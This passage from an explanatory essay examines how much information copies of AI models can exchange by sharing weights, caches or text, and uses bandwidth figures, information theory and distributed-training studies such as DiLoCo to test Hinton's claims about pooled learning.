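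When a practice was hard to transfer between units, managers commonly blamed poor motivation, such as reluctance to share ideas or adopt other people's. Szulanski found three larger obstacles. The receiving unit often lacked the background knowledge to use the practice. Often nobody knew exactly why the practice worked, as with the laser builder and his four theories. Transfers also suffered when the two units had a difficult relationship.

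His data are people's ratings of transfers they knew about, so they show which difficulties occurred together but not what caused them. Someone whose transfer had gone badly might also rate the relationship more harshly. Still, the result agrees with Collins's observation that laboratories with more relevant expertise needed fewer visits, and both suggest that how much a message teaches depends heavily on what the receiver already knows.

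### Demonstrations, recordings and an AI assistant

People regularly pass on tacit knowledge by showing it, and a recording can convey some of it. Polanyi describes how Fuchs, the Los Alamos spy, hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking. The film showed something the photographs lacked, and neither Fuchs nor the camera operator needed to describe it. A film of a working TEA laser would likewise have shown where the capacitor stood, but only a viewer who knew that its position mattered would have looked. Apprentices can also try the task and be corrected, which the Glasgow group needed in order to judge the grease.

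AI can learn from experts' work without the experts having to explain it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied this in *Generative AI at Work*, a 2023 working paper on 5,179 customer support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during text chats with customers. Its developers had trained it on earlier support conversations, labeled with how well each had gone and whether the agent was a top performer.

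Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour on average (15% in the version of the paper published in 2025). The increase was 34% for new and low-skilled agents, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained little. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience in the job did about as well as agents who had no assistant and more than six months' experience.

The pattern is consistent with the assistant passing on habits that good agents had never had to put into words. Low-skilled agents also began to write more like high-skilled ones. But the assistant could have helped beginners in other ways, such as by finding technical information quickly or improving their English. The agents also already worked in text, so whatever the assistant passed on could be contained in written replies, even if nobody had stated it as a rule. The study therefore provides little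 evidence about skills of the hand or eye.

The best evidence that the agents themselves learned something comes from unplanned outages of the assistant, when agents who had been using it still resolved issues faster than they had before they got it.

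## Calculations of how much data AI copies can exchange

To estimate how long it would take to exchange the trillions of bits that Hinton describes, suppose 10,000 copies of a model with one trillion weights each read a different million *tokens*, the fragments of text that language models read and write. A million tokens of English is about 800,000 words, which would take a person about 55 hours to read without stopping. Each copy calculates an update to its weights, and the copies then pool their updates.

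### One update over one link

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. A network link in an AI data centre typically carries 400 gigabits, or 4 × 10¹¹ bits, a second. That is the speed of currently deployed network cards according to Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*. So for one full update:

- 10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits
- 1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes
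- 1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 4 × 10¹¹ bits per second = 40 seconds

The link is about ten billion times faster than reading aloud, which was measured at 39 bits a second. At that rate, a person would need about 13,000 years to speak the update. Using the lower estimate of 13 bits a second, the link is about thirty billion times faster.

The newest equipment is faster. Large models run mainly on *GPUs*, chips that do many calculations at once. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts each GPU's network connection at 1.6 terabits a second, which cuts the 40 seconds to ten. GPUs in the same rack have a faster connection, which NVIDIA lists at 3 terabytes a second per GPU on its product page and 3.6 in preliminary specifications. Both figures appear to add the two directions, so sending 2 terabytes one way would take between 1.1 and 1.3 seconds.

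A real copy of this size also has more than one link, because its weights don't fit on a single GPU. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) spread each copy of Kimi K2, a model with one trillion weights, over 32 GPUs. If all 32 links receive different parts of the weights at full speed, the transfer takes 1.25 seconds.

### Text, activations and KV caches

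The other routes involve much smaller messages. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions needed to calculate the message sizes for a model with eight billion weights.

Its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so each token conveys at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, a maximum reached only if all tokens are equally likely. In English a token averages 3.94 characters, so at Shannon's estimate of one bit per character it conveys about four bits.

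A link can carry 1,000 tokens of text in a fraction of a microsecond, but the sending model has to write them first. LMSYS (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, writes about 113 tokens a second, or about 423 with *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. At four bits a token, those speeds are roughly 450 and 1,700 bits a second, which is 35 and 130 times the lower estimate for speech but still closer to the speed of speech than to that of exchanging weights.

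As the eight-billion-weight model processes a token, each of its 32 layers passes a list of 4,096 numbers, called an activation vector, to the next. At 16 bits per number, each vector takes up 65,536 bits. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, puts the capacity of a vector this long at more than 40,000 bits, which is a correct but low bound.

The KV cache holds a key and a value from every layer. The model has 32 attention heads, the parts of a layer that look back at earlier text. Dividing the 4,096 numbers among them gives each head a width of 128. To save memory, the heads share eight sets of keys and values, so each token needs

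32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 16 bits = 1,048,576 bits.

That is about 60,000 times the token's own 17 bits. Distillation can use even larger messages. If the teacher model supplies a 16-bit probability for every token in the vocabulary, it sends about two million bits for each position in the text.

The table compares the routes for a 1,000-token message (roughly 800 words) and for one full update. All times are for a 400-gigabit link and exclude the time spent preparing or using the message.

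| Route | Bits per message | Time to send | What the models must share | Does it last after the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | At most 17,000 | 0.04 microseconds | A language | Only if someone saves the text |
| Activations, one vector per token | 66 million | 0.16 milliseconds | An internal format, or a converter | No |
| KV cache | 1.05 billion | 2.6 milliseconds | The same weights, or a converter | Only if someone stores the cache |
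| Output probabilities, for distillation | 2.05 billion | 5 milliseconds | A token vocabulary, in the simplest case | Yes, once the receiver has trained on them |
| Weights, 8-billion-weight model | 128 billion | 0.32 seconds | The same layout, with weights that correspond | Yes |
| Weights, 1-trillion-weight model | 16 trillion | 40 seconds | The same layout, with weights that correspond | Yes |

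KV caches already move between machines at about these speeds. Some companies use one group of GPUs to process a prompt and another to generate the reply, so the first group must send its cache to the second. Licker and colleagues timed this for a model with 235 billion weights. With a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, each layer took 2.3 milliseconds to compute and 0.7 milliseconds to send. The system could send one layer while computing the next, so the transfer added almost no delay. Both groups ran the same model on the same task, so the test did not show whether a cache helps one model explain something to another.

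### Getting the result to every copy

Sending one update to one place takes 40 seconds, but all 10,000 copies need the combined result. If every copy sent its full update to every other, each would receive 9,999 updates of 2 terabytes, which would take more than four and a half days over one link.

To average their updates, the copies can send less data by adding the updates together along the way. The copies form a ring, and each cuts its update into 10,000 pieces. On the first lap, each piece passes from copy to copy, and every copy adds its own numbers for that piece. On the second lap, the copies pass the totals around until each copy has all of them. Engineers call this a *ring all-reduce*. With *n* copies, each one sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the update. For 10,000 copies, that is almost exactly twice the size, or 4 terabytes, which takes 80 seconds. Adding copies barely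 changes the amount each one has to send, but it adds steps at which a delay can hold up the ring.

Published measurements mostly cover a simpler job, sending finished weights from one place to several copies. This happens constantly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Copies of the model attempt the tasks, and a separate group of GPUs, the trainer, calculates new weights and sends them to the copies.

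Hao and colleagues sent the trillion weights of Kimi K2 to four copies in 7.53 seconds, six times the 1.25-second minimum that the network links allowed. The receiving software would have run out of memory if it had accepted all parts of the model at once, so the trainer's eight groups of machines had to take turns sending them. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), sending the data over the network took about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine, but the whole update took 15 to 18 seconds. Gathering the weights, converting them to the receiver's format and loading them took the rest of the time.

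Better engineering can remove much of this overhead. Licker and colleagues updated a trillion-weight model in about 1.2 seconds by having each of 256 training GPUs send its part of the weights directly to the GPUs that needed it. They also halved the data by converting the weights to 8 bits. *Checkpoint engine*, software from the developer of Kimi K2, updates that model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds, according to its documentation.

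### Slow links between sites

Ten thousand copies might not fit in one building. Their weights alone would fill the memory of about 70,000 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs, and NVIDIA allows for 40,000 of those in a 100-megawatt data centre. Larger data centres exist, but links can slow down even inside one site. Meta's network for Llama 3 connected GPUs at full speed within groups of 3,072, but had only a seventh of that capacity between groups. If every GPU sent data to another group at once, the 40-second transfer would take almost five minutes.

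Links between sites are even slower. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, a speed he considers achievable with existing internet connections between data centres. Sending a 2-terabyte update over such a link would take from 53 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes.

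Ordinary training needs far more than this because it exchanges gradients at every step, and steps are often seconds apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the Google paper behind Douillard's article, simulated a model with five billion weights across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed links that carry 198 gigabits a second. A method that synchronises less often and compresses its messages needed 0.84 gigabits a second. When the team tried ordinary training with a 12-billion-weight model spread across the country, each step took more than 10 to 20 times as long as with the less demanding method in one place. The team had reserved no extra network capacity for this test, and notes that a planned large-scale run would reserve some.

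Public internet connections can be even slower. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run in which sending 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average. At that rate, sending 2 terabytes would take seven and a half hours.

They found that much of this traffic can be unnecessary. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a 16-bit weight's value usually disappears in rounding. Reinforcement learning changes weights in very small steps, and in tests on five models with up to seven billion weights, about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same from one step to the next. The trainer can therefore send only the values that changed, and the receiver still ends up with identical weights. This made the messages more than 100 times smaller. The trainer keeps a more precise version of the weights, where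 small changes build up until they are large enough to send.

If the same saving applied to a trillion-weight model, its update would shrink from 2 terabytes to about 20 gigabytes. But the saving depends on small steps, and other kinds of training often use larger ones. The gradients were also almost entirely non-zero.

### Waiting for the slowest copy

An average of 10,000 updates can't be completed until the last one arrives. Even in the 1.2-second transfer by Licker and colleagues, the GPU they examined spent 357 milliseconds, more than a quarter of the time, waiting for other GPUs.

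Differences in hardware make the delays longer. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a run on eight groups of chips from two generations. The slowest group was already 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation in speed. When all eight groups had to wait for one another, the system did useful work only 84% of the time.

Chip failures cause longer stops. If each chip fails once a year, which the paper calls an aggressive assumption, a system of 70,000 chips will have a failure about every seven and a half minutes. In the paper's simulation of 150,000 chips, ordinary training did useful work 72% of the time, compared with 88% when the system could drop failed machines and carry on. The copies can also average only what has arrived so far, but then they no longer all hold the same weights at every moment.

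### What Hinton's ratio compares

Hinton's figure of trillions of bits a second is realistic for copies in one data centre. In the test by Hao and colleagues, each copy received about two trillion bits a second, which is 200 billion times the ten bits a second that Hinton gives for people. A 2-gigabit-per-second link between regions is 200 million times as fast as people, and the 14-minute transfer was about 60 million times as fast. So his "millions of times" and "billions of times" could both be right for different networks.

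All of these ratios divide the capacity of a link between AI copies by the information rate of human communication, so they exclude predictable bits only on the human side. Comparing the capacities of both channels gives a much smaller ratio. For example, a 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry about 100,000 times as much data as a video call that uses four million bits a second.

Neither capacity measures how much the receiver learns. In the example, the million tokens that a copy reads contain at most 17 million bits, so its update is almost a million times larger than the text it came from. Together, the 10,000 copies read at most 1.7 × 10¹¹ bits of text, or 21 gigabytes, which is about a hundredth of the size of one update. Any copy could receive all of this text over the same link in less than half a second.

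The copies would still have to process that text. Reading ten billion tokens would take about six days at the speed Licker and colleagues measured for a 235-billion-weight model on four GPUs, and training on the tokens would take longer. Exchanging updates lets the copies divide this work, but they have to send far more data than the text contains.

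## Theory: why bits per second can mislead

Each copy in the example turns a million tokens of text into an update of 16 trillion bits. "Bits" can refer to three things here. The *capacity* of a message is the most information a message of its size could carry. Its *content* is how much it reduces the receiver's uncertainty about something, in this case the sender's experience. Its *usefulness* is how much better the receiver performs after getting it.

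The three can differ widely even in the fruit network. Copy A received the record of one melon that sold for $3.40 and sent two changes, +0.1 and 0. At 16 bits per number, the message has a capacity of 32 bits. Suppose copy B already knew that the record was for one melon, priced at either $3.40 or $3.50 with equal odds. Copy B can use the message to determine which price is correct, so its content is one bit. If copy B will only ever price pineapples, the message is useless to it.

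### What an update can contain about the text

Information theorists measure content as *mutual information*. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define it as

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, or the number of bits of uncertainty about X before the message arrives. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the receiver knows Y. For example, the roll of a fair eight-sided die has three bits of entropy. Someone who hears that the result was even still has four possibilities left, or two bits of uncertainty, so the message contained one bit about the roll.

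Now suppose that person describes the roll to a friend. She can talk for an hour, but she can't give the friend more than one bit about the result, because one bit is all she has. This is the *data-processing inequality*. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing a message can lose information about its source but can never add any.

For the copies, let T be all the text they read, W the starting weights they share, U their combined update, and R the weights of a receiver that has applied it. Then

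I(T; R | W) ≤ I(T; U | W) ≤ H(T | W)

The "| W" means we count only information that the starting model could not already predict. The receiver can't get more information about the text than the update contains, and the update can't contain more than the text did.

The amount of information in the text depends on how well the starting model predicts it. Shannon's estimate for English gave about four bits a token. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) uses about three, and *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives about one as the usual figure for language models. At an intermediate value of 2.5 bits, the ten billion tokens hold 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about three gigabytes, which is roughly 600 times less than one update.

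Most of the update's bits therefore give no new information about the text. Anyone who had the text, the starting weights and the training program, including its random choices, could calculate the whole update without receiving it.

A message can have more capacity than the information it contains, but people sometimes treat the two as the same. Liu, for example, concludes from the capacities of a token and an activation vector that sending the vector preserves thousands of times more information. The model calculates the vector from its input, so if the input was a ten-token question, the vector contains at most 170 bits about the question, or 17 per token, however many digits it has. The vector may still be worth sending because it holds information about alternative outputs that a single word leaves out, but only an experiment can show whether a receiver uses that information.

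### Why copies might send weights anyway

The data-processing inequality limits a message's content but not its usefulness. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can take impractically long. In principle, a person who has the product already has all the information about the primes, so a message that names them has no content, but it is still very useful. Researchers have proposed measures of information that account for the receiver's limits. Morris and colleagues relate their method to one of these, *V-information*, which counts only what a model of a given size could extract from a signal.

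An update is useful in the same way, since it saves the receiver the work of training on the text. The receiver can't consult all the text directly, because ten billion tokens will not fit in a *context window*, the stretch of text a model can process at once. A window of a million tokens would hold only one copy's reading. Storing the KV cache for all the text doesn't help either. At the million bits a token calculated for the eight-billion-weight model, the cache would take up about 1,300 terabytes, some 80,000 times the size of that model's weights.

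So weight changes may well be the practical way to pool that much reading. For a few pages of notes, sharing the text is more practical, because a model can read a few thousand tokens in seconds and a full weight update would be billions of times larger than the notes.

### How much of an update the copies can leave out

If most of an update is redundant, copies should be able to shorten it drastically without learning less. Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft did this in 2014 with speech recognition networks. During training, they rounded every number in the gradient to a single bit, which recorded little more than whether the weight should go up or down. Each machine added its rounding errors to its next gradient, and the networks lost almost no accuracy.

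Yujun Lin and colleagues went further in *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017). Their machines sent only the largest 0.1% of the numbers in each gradient and saved the rest, adding them up until they were large enough to send. This made the messages 270 to 600 times smaller with no loss of accuracy on image, speech and language tasks, though the networks were tiny by current standards. The method delays most of the small changes instead of discarding them, so the result shows only that the receivers didn't need those numbers at that step. The hundredfold saving that Miahi and Belilovsky found in reinforcement learning came from rounding instead.

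Weights also take up far more bits than the information they store. Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can store by training small language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so it held exactly 704 bits. The team then calculated how many bits a trained model saved when used to compress the sequences. As the datasets grew, the savings rose, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The models used 16 bits to store each weight. Doubling that to 32 raised the average savings only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

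Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts instead of random sequences and found that a model stored about two bits of knowledge per weight if it saw each fact 1,000 times in training. Rounding the weights to eight bits after training did not lower this figure, but rounding them to four bits lowered it to 0.7. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range from such studies at two to four bits per weight. That range is probably too narrow, because *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with a different family of small networks and found only about 0.8. All of these tests measure how much a particular training procedure stored, so their results are lower bounds on what the weights could hold.

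At 3.6 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model can store 3.6 trillion bits, less than a quarter of the 16 trillion bits its weights occupy. The ten billion tokens would take up 0.7% of that capacity, or about 3% at the lowest estimate of capacity. They would all fit in an empty model, but a trained model already stores other information.

These measurements also lower the estimate of how much a model keeps from its training. Ord checked the figure of three bits a token by dividing his estimate of GPT-4's size, a trillion weights or 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, and got the same answer. But he counted 30 bits for each weight. At 3.6 bits, the same model could hold only about 0.36 bits for each training token, so it must have lost most of the detail. Much of that detail may not matter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks contain fewer than 14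 billion bits of knowledge in 20.5 billion words, or less than 0.7 bits a word.

### Learning from a pass or a fail

Reinforcement learning is an extreme case, because a model can produce tens of thousands of tokens in one attempt at a task and learn from a single score at the end. Thinking Machines uses the data-processing inequality to limit how much one attempt, or *episode*, can teach. In the usual method, the update from an episode is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change in the weights that would make the model more likely to repeat what it just did, and the model can calculate it without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. Only the number, called the *advantage*, depends on the score. If G is the update and F is the unknown rule that assigns the scores, then

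I(G; F | history) ≤ H(advantage)

An episode graded pass or fail supplies at most about one bit, whatever the model's size. A run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained on 5.3 million episodes, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or under 700 kilobytes. Thinking Machines notes that other algorithms might get more from an episode, for example by training the model to predict what it will observe.

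Most episodes supply less than one bit. Patel works through the simplest case in *bits per sample*, where the answer is a single token and the model gets it right with probability *p*. Seeing the correct answer gives the model log₂(1/*p*) bits. Hearing only "right" or "wrong" gives it, on average,

p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

If a model has an even chance of answering correctly, seeing the right answer and hearing whether its own answer was right are each worth one bit. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, seeing the answer is worth about ten bits and hearing the verdict about 0.011.

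If a model receives so little information in training, a very small update should be enough to hold it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* with a model of about seven billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train 13 additional numbers, which a fixed formula turned into changes throughout the network. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, and they raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. When the team instead trained the 13 numbers on worked solutions, the score reached only 83%, and matching the reinforcement learning result took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. They argue that a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its words matter, so the model has to learn them all.

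The jump from 76% to 91% may overstate the effect. In another set of tests in the same paper, the model already scored 88.2% on these problems before this training, and training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised that to 91.8%. Averaged over six sets of problems, most of them harder, the 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all of the model's weights raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training. The tests covered only mathematics, and models from the Llama family needed roughly ten times as many numbers as this one. This model belongs to the Qwen family, and its earlier training may have included similar problems.

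Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the idea beyond mathematics in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning to improve a four-billion-weight model by training an *adapter*, a small set of numbers added to a fixed model. They then distilled the adapter into just 3,984 numbers and rounded each to one of five values. The final updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, under a kilobyte each, and kept 84 to 97% of the larger adapter's accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The model's full weights would take eight million times as many bits as the longest update. An update this short can't contain the answers to the 456,285 mathematics questions in the training set, so most of the improvement must come from something more general. Zhu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a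 mathematical guarantee about performance on new questions from the same source. They have not shown that equally short updates work for much larger models.

Adding capacity can even lower performance. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), an adapter with 22 million trainable numbers scored 78.1% on hard mathematics problems, while one with 174 million scored 73.1%. Training collapsed with 348 million, and the score was 4.7%. Each result comes from a single run, so the gap between the first two may be due to chance.

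A 26-byte message works only because the receiver already has the seven billion weights that the message adjusts. Morris and colleagues suspect that the message's 13 numbers mainly changed the model's style, for example by making its solutions longer, and that the model already had the necessary mathematics. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this. An adapter with less than 0.5% of a model's weights, trained by distillation on only 100 problems, matched the accuracy of a model trained through reinforcement learning.

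None of this would help a copy that has to pass on ten billion tokens of unfamiliar facts, because a few relevant bits can fix a small shortfall but can't teach something as large as a new language. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes the difference to how relevant the bits are. Learning to predict text supplies many bits, but most of them concern details that don't affect whether the model can do a given task. A pass-or-fail score supplies only one bit, but that bit is about whether the model succeeded. According to the post, training a model on the full text of its own successful attempts works less well than training it on the scores, even though the text supplies many more bits.

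### When a few words are enough

Counting bits can also make human communication look poorer than it is. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs seated pairs of students on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures. One student had to tell the other, using only speech, how to order the figures. They did this six times, with a new order each time.

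The student giving directions used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and eight in the sixth. One student first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater". Once the partners had worked out a name for each figure, they could use it instead of describing the figure again.

Twelve figures can be arranged in about 479 million orders, so the directions had to convey about 29 bits in every round. At one bit per character and five characters per word, they contained roughly 2,500 bits in the first round and 480 in the last. The partners were doing the same job with a fifth of the speech, but measuring the information in their words would suggest that they were sharing less and less.

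A short message can save a listener a lot of work when it points to something they already know. The Glasgow physicists could hardly have acted on "a little less grease" before they met Checkhov. After they had spent a 90-hour week beside him, those four words, which contain perhaps 20 bits, might have saved them a day, mostly because of what they had already learned.

The experiment is limited as evidence about teaching because the labels referred to figures both students could see from the start, and neither student had to learn a skill or a new idea. It shows that people can communicate in few words once they have common ground, but the students used most of their words to build that common ground. Copies of a model begin with far more in common than any two people, which is why 26 bytes can change so much. For the same reason, a short text from one copy to another may have more effect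 than its length suggests.

### Does pooling only make up for slow learning?

Hinton gave a lecture called "Two Paths to Intelligence" on 25 May 2023 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). The following week, Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, questioned on his blog whether sharing weights is the decisive advantage Hinton believes it is. Neural networks learn much less than people do from each example, so pooling the experience of thousands of copies may only make up for that weakness.

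Huszár has a point about how little a model learns from experience. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who has started several companies and learned from everything that happened along the way. Very little of what she knows came from whether the last one succeeded, but a model trained on that outcome alone would get at most one bit.

But having many copies can make up for slow learning. Suppose a copy learns only a thousandth as much from each page as a person would. If 10,000 copies read different pages and their lessons add up, the group learns ten times as much as one person who reads a single copy's share. The lessons add up only if the pages teach different things. If every copy reads another version of the same story, averaging what they learned gives them one lesson with less noise.

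Someone who read for eight hours a day for 50 years, at the average speed Brysbaert found, would read about two billion words, or 2.6 billion tokens. Ord's figure for GPT-4's training data is almost 4,000 times that. If chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, as Hinton claims, they must have learned roughly as much from each word as this reader, and pooling would be a true gain. However, nobody has measured human and chatbot knowledge in comparable units, and people learn a great deal without reading.

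The best answer to Huszár is that models don't always learn slowly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that a language model with a strong base can improve markedly in as few as ten steps of reinforcement learning, each based on a batch of attempts. Earlier networks that started from nothing needed enormous amounts of practice at simple video games that a person picks up in minutes. On this view, the person, like the pretrained model, learns quickly because most of the learning happened earlier. Building the base is slow, but copies can share the result of that too.

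This answer is strongest where examples are plentiful and a model already comes close to succeeding, while Huszár's objection is stronger where experience is scarce. If a disease has affected only three patients, ten thousand copies of a model can't each read a different million tokens about it, and whoever learns most from each case has the advantage.

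## Training experiments on pooling updates

Whenever developers train a large language model, they pool updates from many copies of it. If the copies exchange gradients at every step, splitting the work doesn't make the model worse. The combined model usually gets worse if the copies train separately for longer between exchanges, or if more copies take part, although better ways of combining updates recover some of the lost performance.

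### Averaging at every step

The copies of the fruit network averaged their gradients at every step, a method called *data-parallel training*. Mittone and Aldinucci (2026), in *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning*, call it the most common basis for training on many chips.

A network with one weight shows the effect of averaging updates. Two copies of it price a melon at $2.40. Copy A is trained on a melon that sold for $3.40 and copy B on one that sold for $3.60, so their estimates are $1.00 and $1.20 too low. If each correction is a tenth of the error, the corrections are $0.10 and $0.12. Adding their average, $0.11, brings both copies to $2.51. A single network trained on both records in one batch would also reach $2.51, because its average error would be $1.10 and its correction $0.11.

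The same is true of a trillion weights, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ ½(L_A + L_B) = ½(∇L_A + ∇L_B)

Here L_A and L_B measure the two copies' errors on batches of equal size, and ∇ means "the gradient of". *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes data-parallel training as equivalent to training one learner with a larger batch.

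In data-parallel training, a fact that only one copy reads changes the shared weights exactly as much as it would if one machine read everything. No other way of pooling updates preserves so much. But the copies always hold the same weights, so no copy ever knows anything the others don't, and the method is better described as one learner running on many machines than as a group of learners teaching one another. To share knowledge this way, Hinton's thousand students would have to merge their brains every few pages, long before any of them had finished a course.

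More copies also mean a larger batch, which makes each step more accurate but still yields only one step. Mittone and Aldinucci tried a compromise while training a model with eight billion weights on 512 GPUs. They divided the GPUs into groups that averaged gradients at every step, and averaged weights between groups only occasionally. This processed data up to eight times faster than the ordinary method and cut *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 4.5. However, they used the same settings for both methods. The ordinary method might have done better with more tuning, because much larger batches usually need different settings.

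### Letting the copies train alone

*Low-communication training* lets copies learn separately for many steps between exchanges. The simplest version, *federated averaging*, comes from work on data that has to stay on users' own devices. It repeats four steps:

1. Every copy starts from the same weights.
2. Each copy trains alone on its own data for *H* steps.
3. The copies average their weights, usually giving more influence to those that processed more data.
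4. Every copy replaces its weights with the average.

If *H* is one and the batches are equal, this is ordinary data-parallel training. In practice, *H* can range from a few batches to several passes through a copy's data.

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, changes how the copies combine their results. It treats the distance each copy has moved as if it were a gradient, and uses the average to take a larger "outer" step:

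Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ − θₘ)

v ← μv + Δ

θ_new = θ − η(Δ + μv)

θ stands for the weights at the start of the round, θₘ for copy *m*'s weights after its *H* steps, and M for the number of copies. Δ is the average movement, with its sign reversed. The running total v, called *momentum*, carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. μ sets how much of it to keep, and η sets the size of the step. If η is 1 and μ is 0, the outer step is a plain average.

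Suppose the two copies start a round at $2.40 per melon and reach $2.80 and $3.00 on their own. Their plain average is $2.90, but with μ at 0.9 and η at 0.7, the first outer step goes to about $3.07, higher than either copy reached. This helps when successive rounds move the weights in the same direction. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, momentum greatly improved the resulting models compared with plain averaging.

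### Streaming and decoupled training

DiLoCo exchanges updates less often, but each exchange still involves the whole model at once, and the copies have to wait for it. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) splits the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The copies keep training while a fragment is in transit, so the averaged version arrives a few steps late. According to *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), Streaming DiLoCo's developers found that delays of up to five steps did negligible harm. LACCO is a newer method that lets copies train throughout the exchange without using outdated averages. Its developers have so far tested it on models with up to half a billion weights.

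With Streaming DiLoCo, the copies still have to train in sync, so one slow machine can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes that requirement. A central program called the *syncer* keeps the shared weights. In Google's experiments, the syncer collected one of 24 fragments at each step, combined the versions it received, and sent the result back. It could proceed with only one copy's version, but waited briefly for others if there was time. A copy that falls behind catches up as new fragments arrive, and one that has failed gets a full set of weights from a healthy copy.

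The brief wait mattered when the team trained a two-billion-weight model on its mix of two chip generations. When the syncer waited for all eight copies, the model averaged 54.4% on text tests and 37.6% on image tests. When the syncer took whatever arrived first, the scores fell to 51.4% and 25.7%. With the brief wait, the scores were 55.3% and 37.0%, and no chips sat idle.

Most of the saving in bandwidth comes from exchanging fragments in the background. In the simulation with eight data centres and one-second steps, that alone cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second for ordinary training to 3.3, before any compression. With five-second steps, it cut the requirement from 40 to 0.68.

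The table compares the resulting models with ones Google trained in the ordinary way. Each score is an average over seven tests, and the decoupled runs used eight copies.

| Weights | Training tokens | Text tests: ordinary | Text tests: decoupled | Image tests: ordinary | Image tests: decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
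| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores differ by less than a point and the image scores by about two points at most, and neither method is consistently ahead. Some of the differences are probably noise. When the team gave two of the five-billion-weight models the same further training, the decoupled model scored 35.4% on school mathematics and the ordinary one 23.8%, but the ordinary model did better on a test of knowledge, with 21.4% to the decoupled model's 18.6%.

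The team also found that the copies' updates were almost perpendicular to one another, meaning they changed the weights in nearly unrelated directions. The average of eight perpendicular updates of equal length is only 1/√8, or about 35%, as long as each one. The team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately. With 16 copies, this raised the text score from 52.7% to 54.5% and the image score from 28.2% to 33.6%. Some of the difference between updates from copies that draw on the same collection of text may be separate knowledge, and some is certainly noise from the particular batches, but the experiment doesn't show how much comes from each.

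### More copies and longer separation

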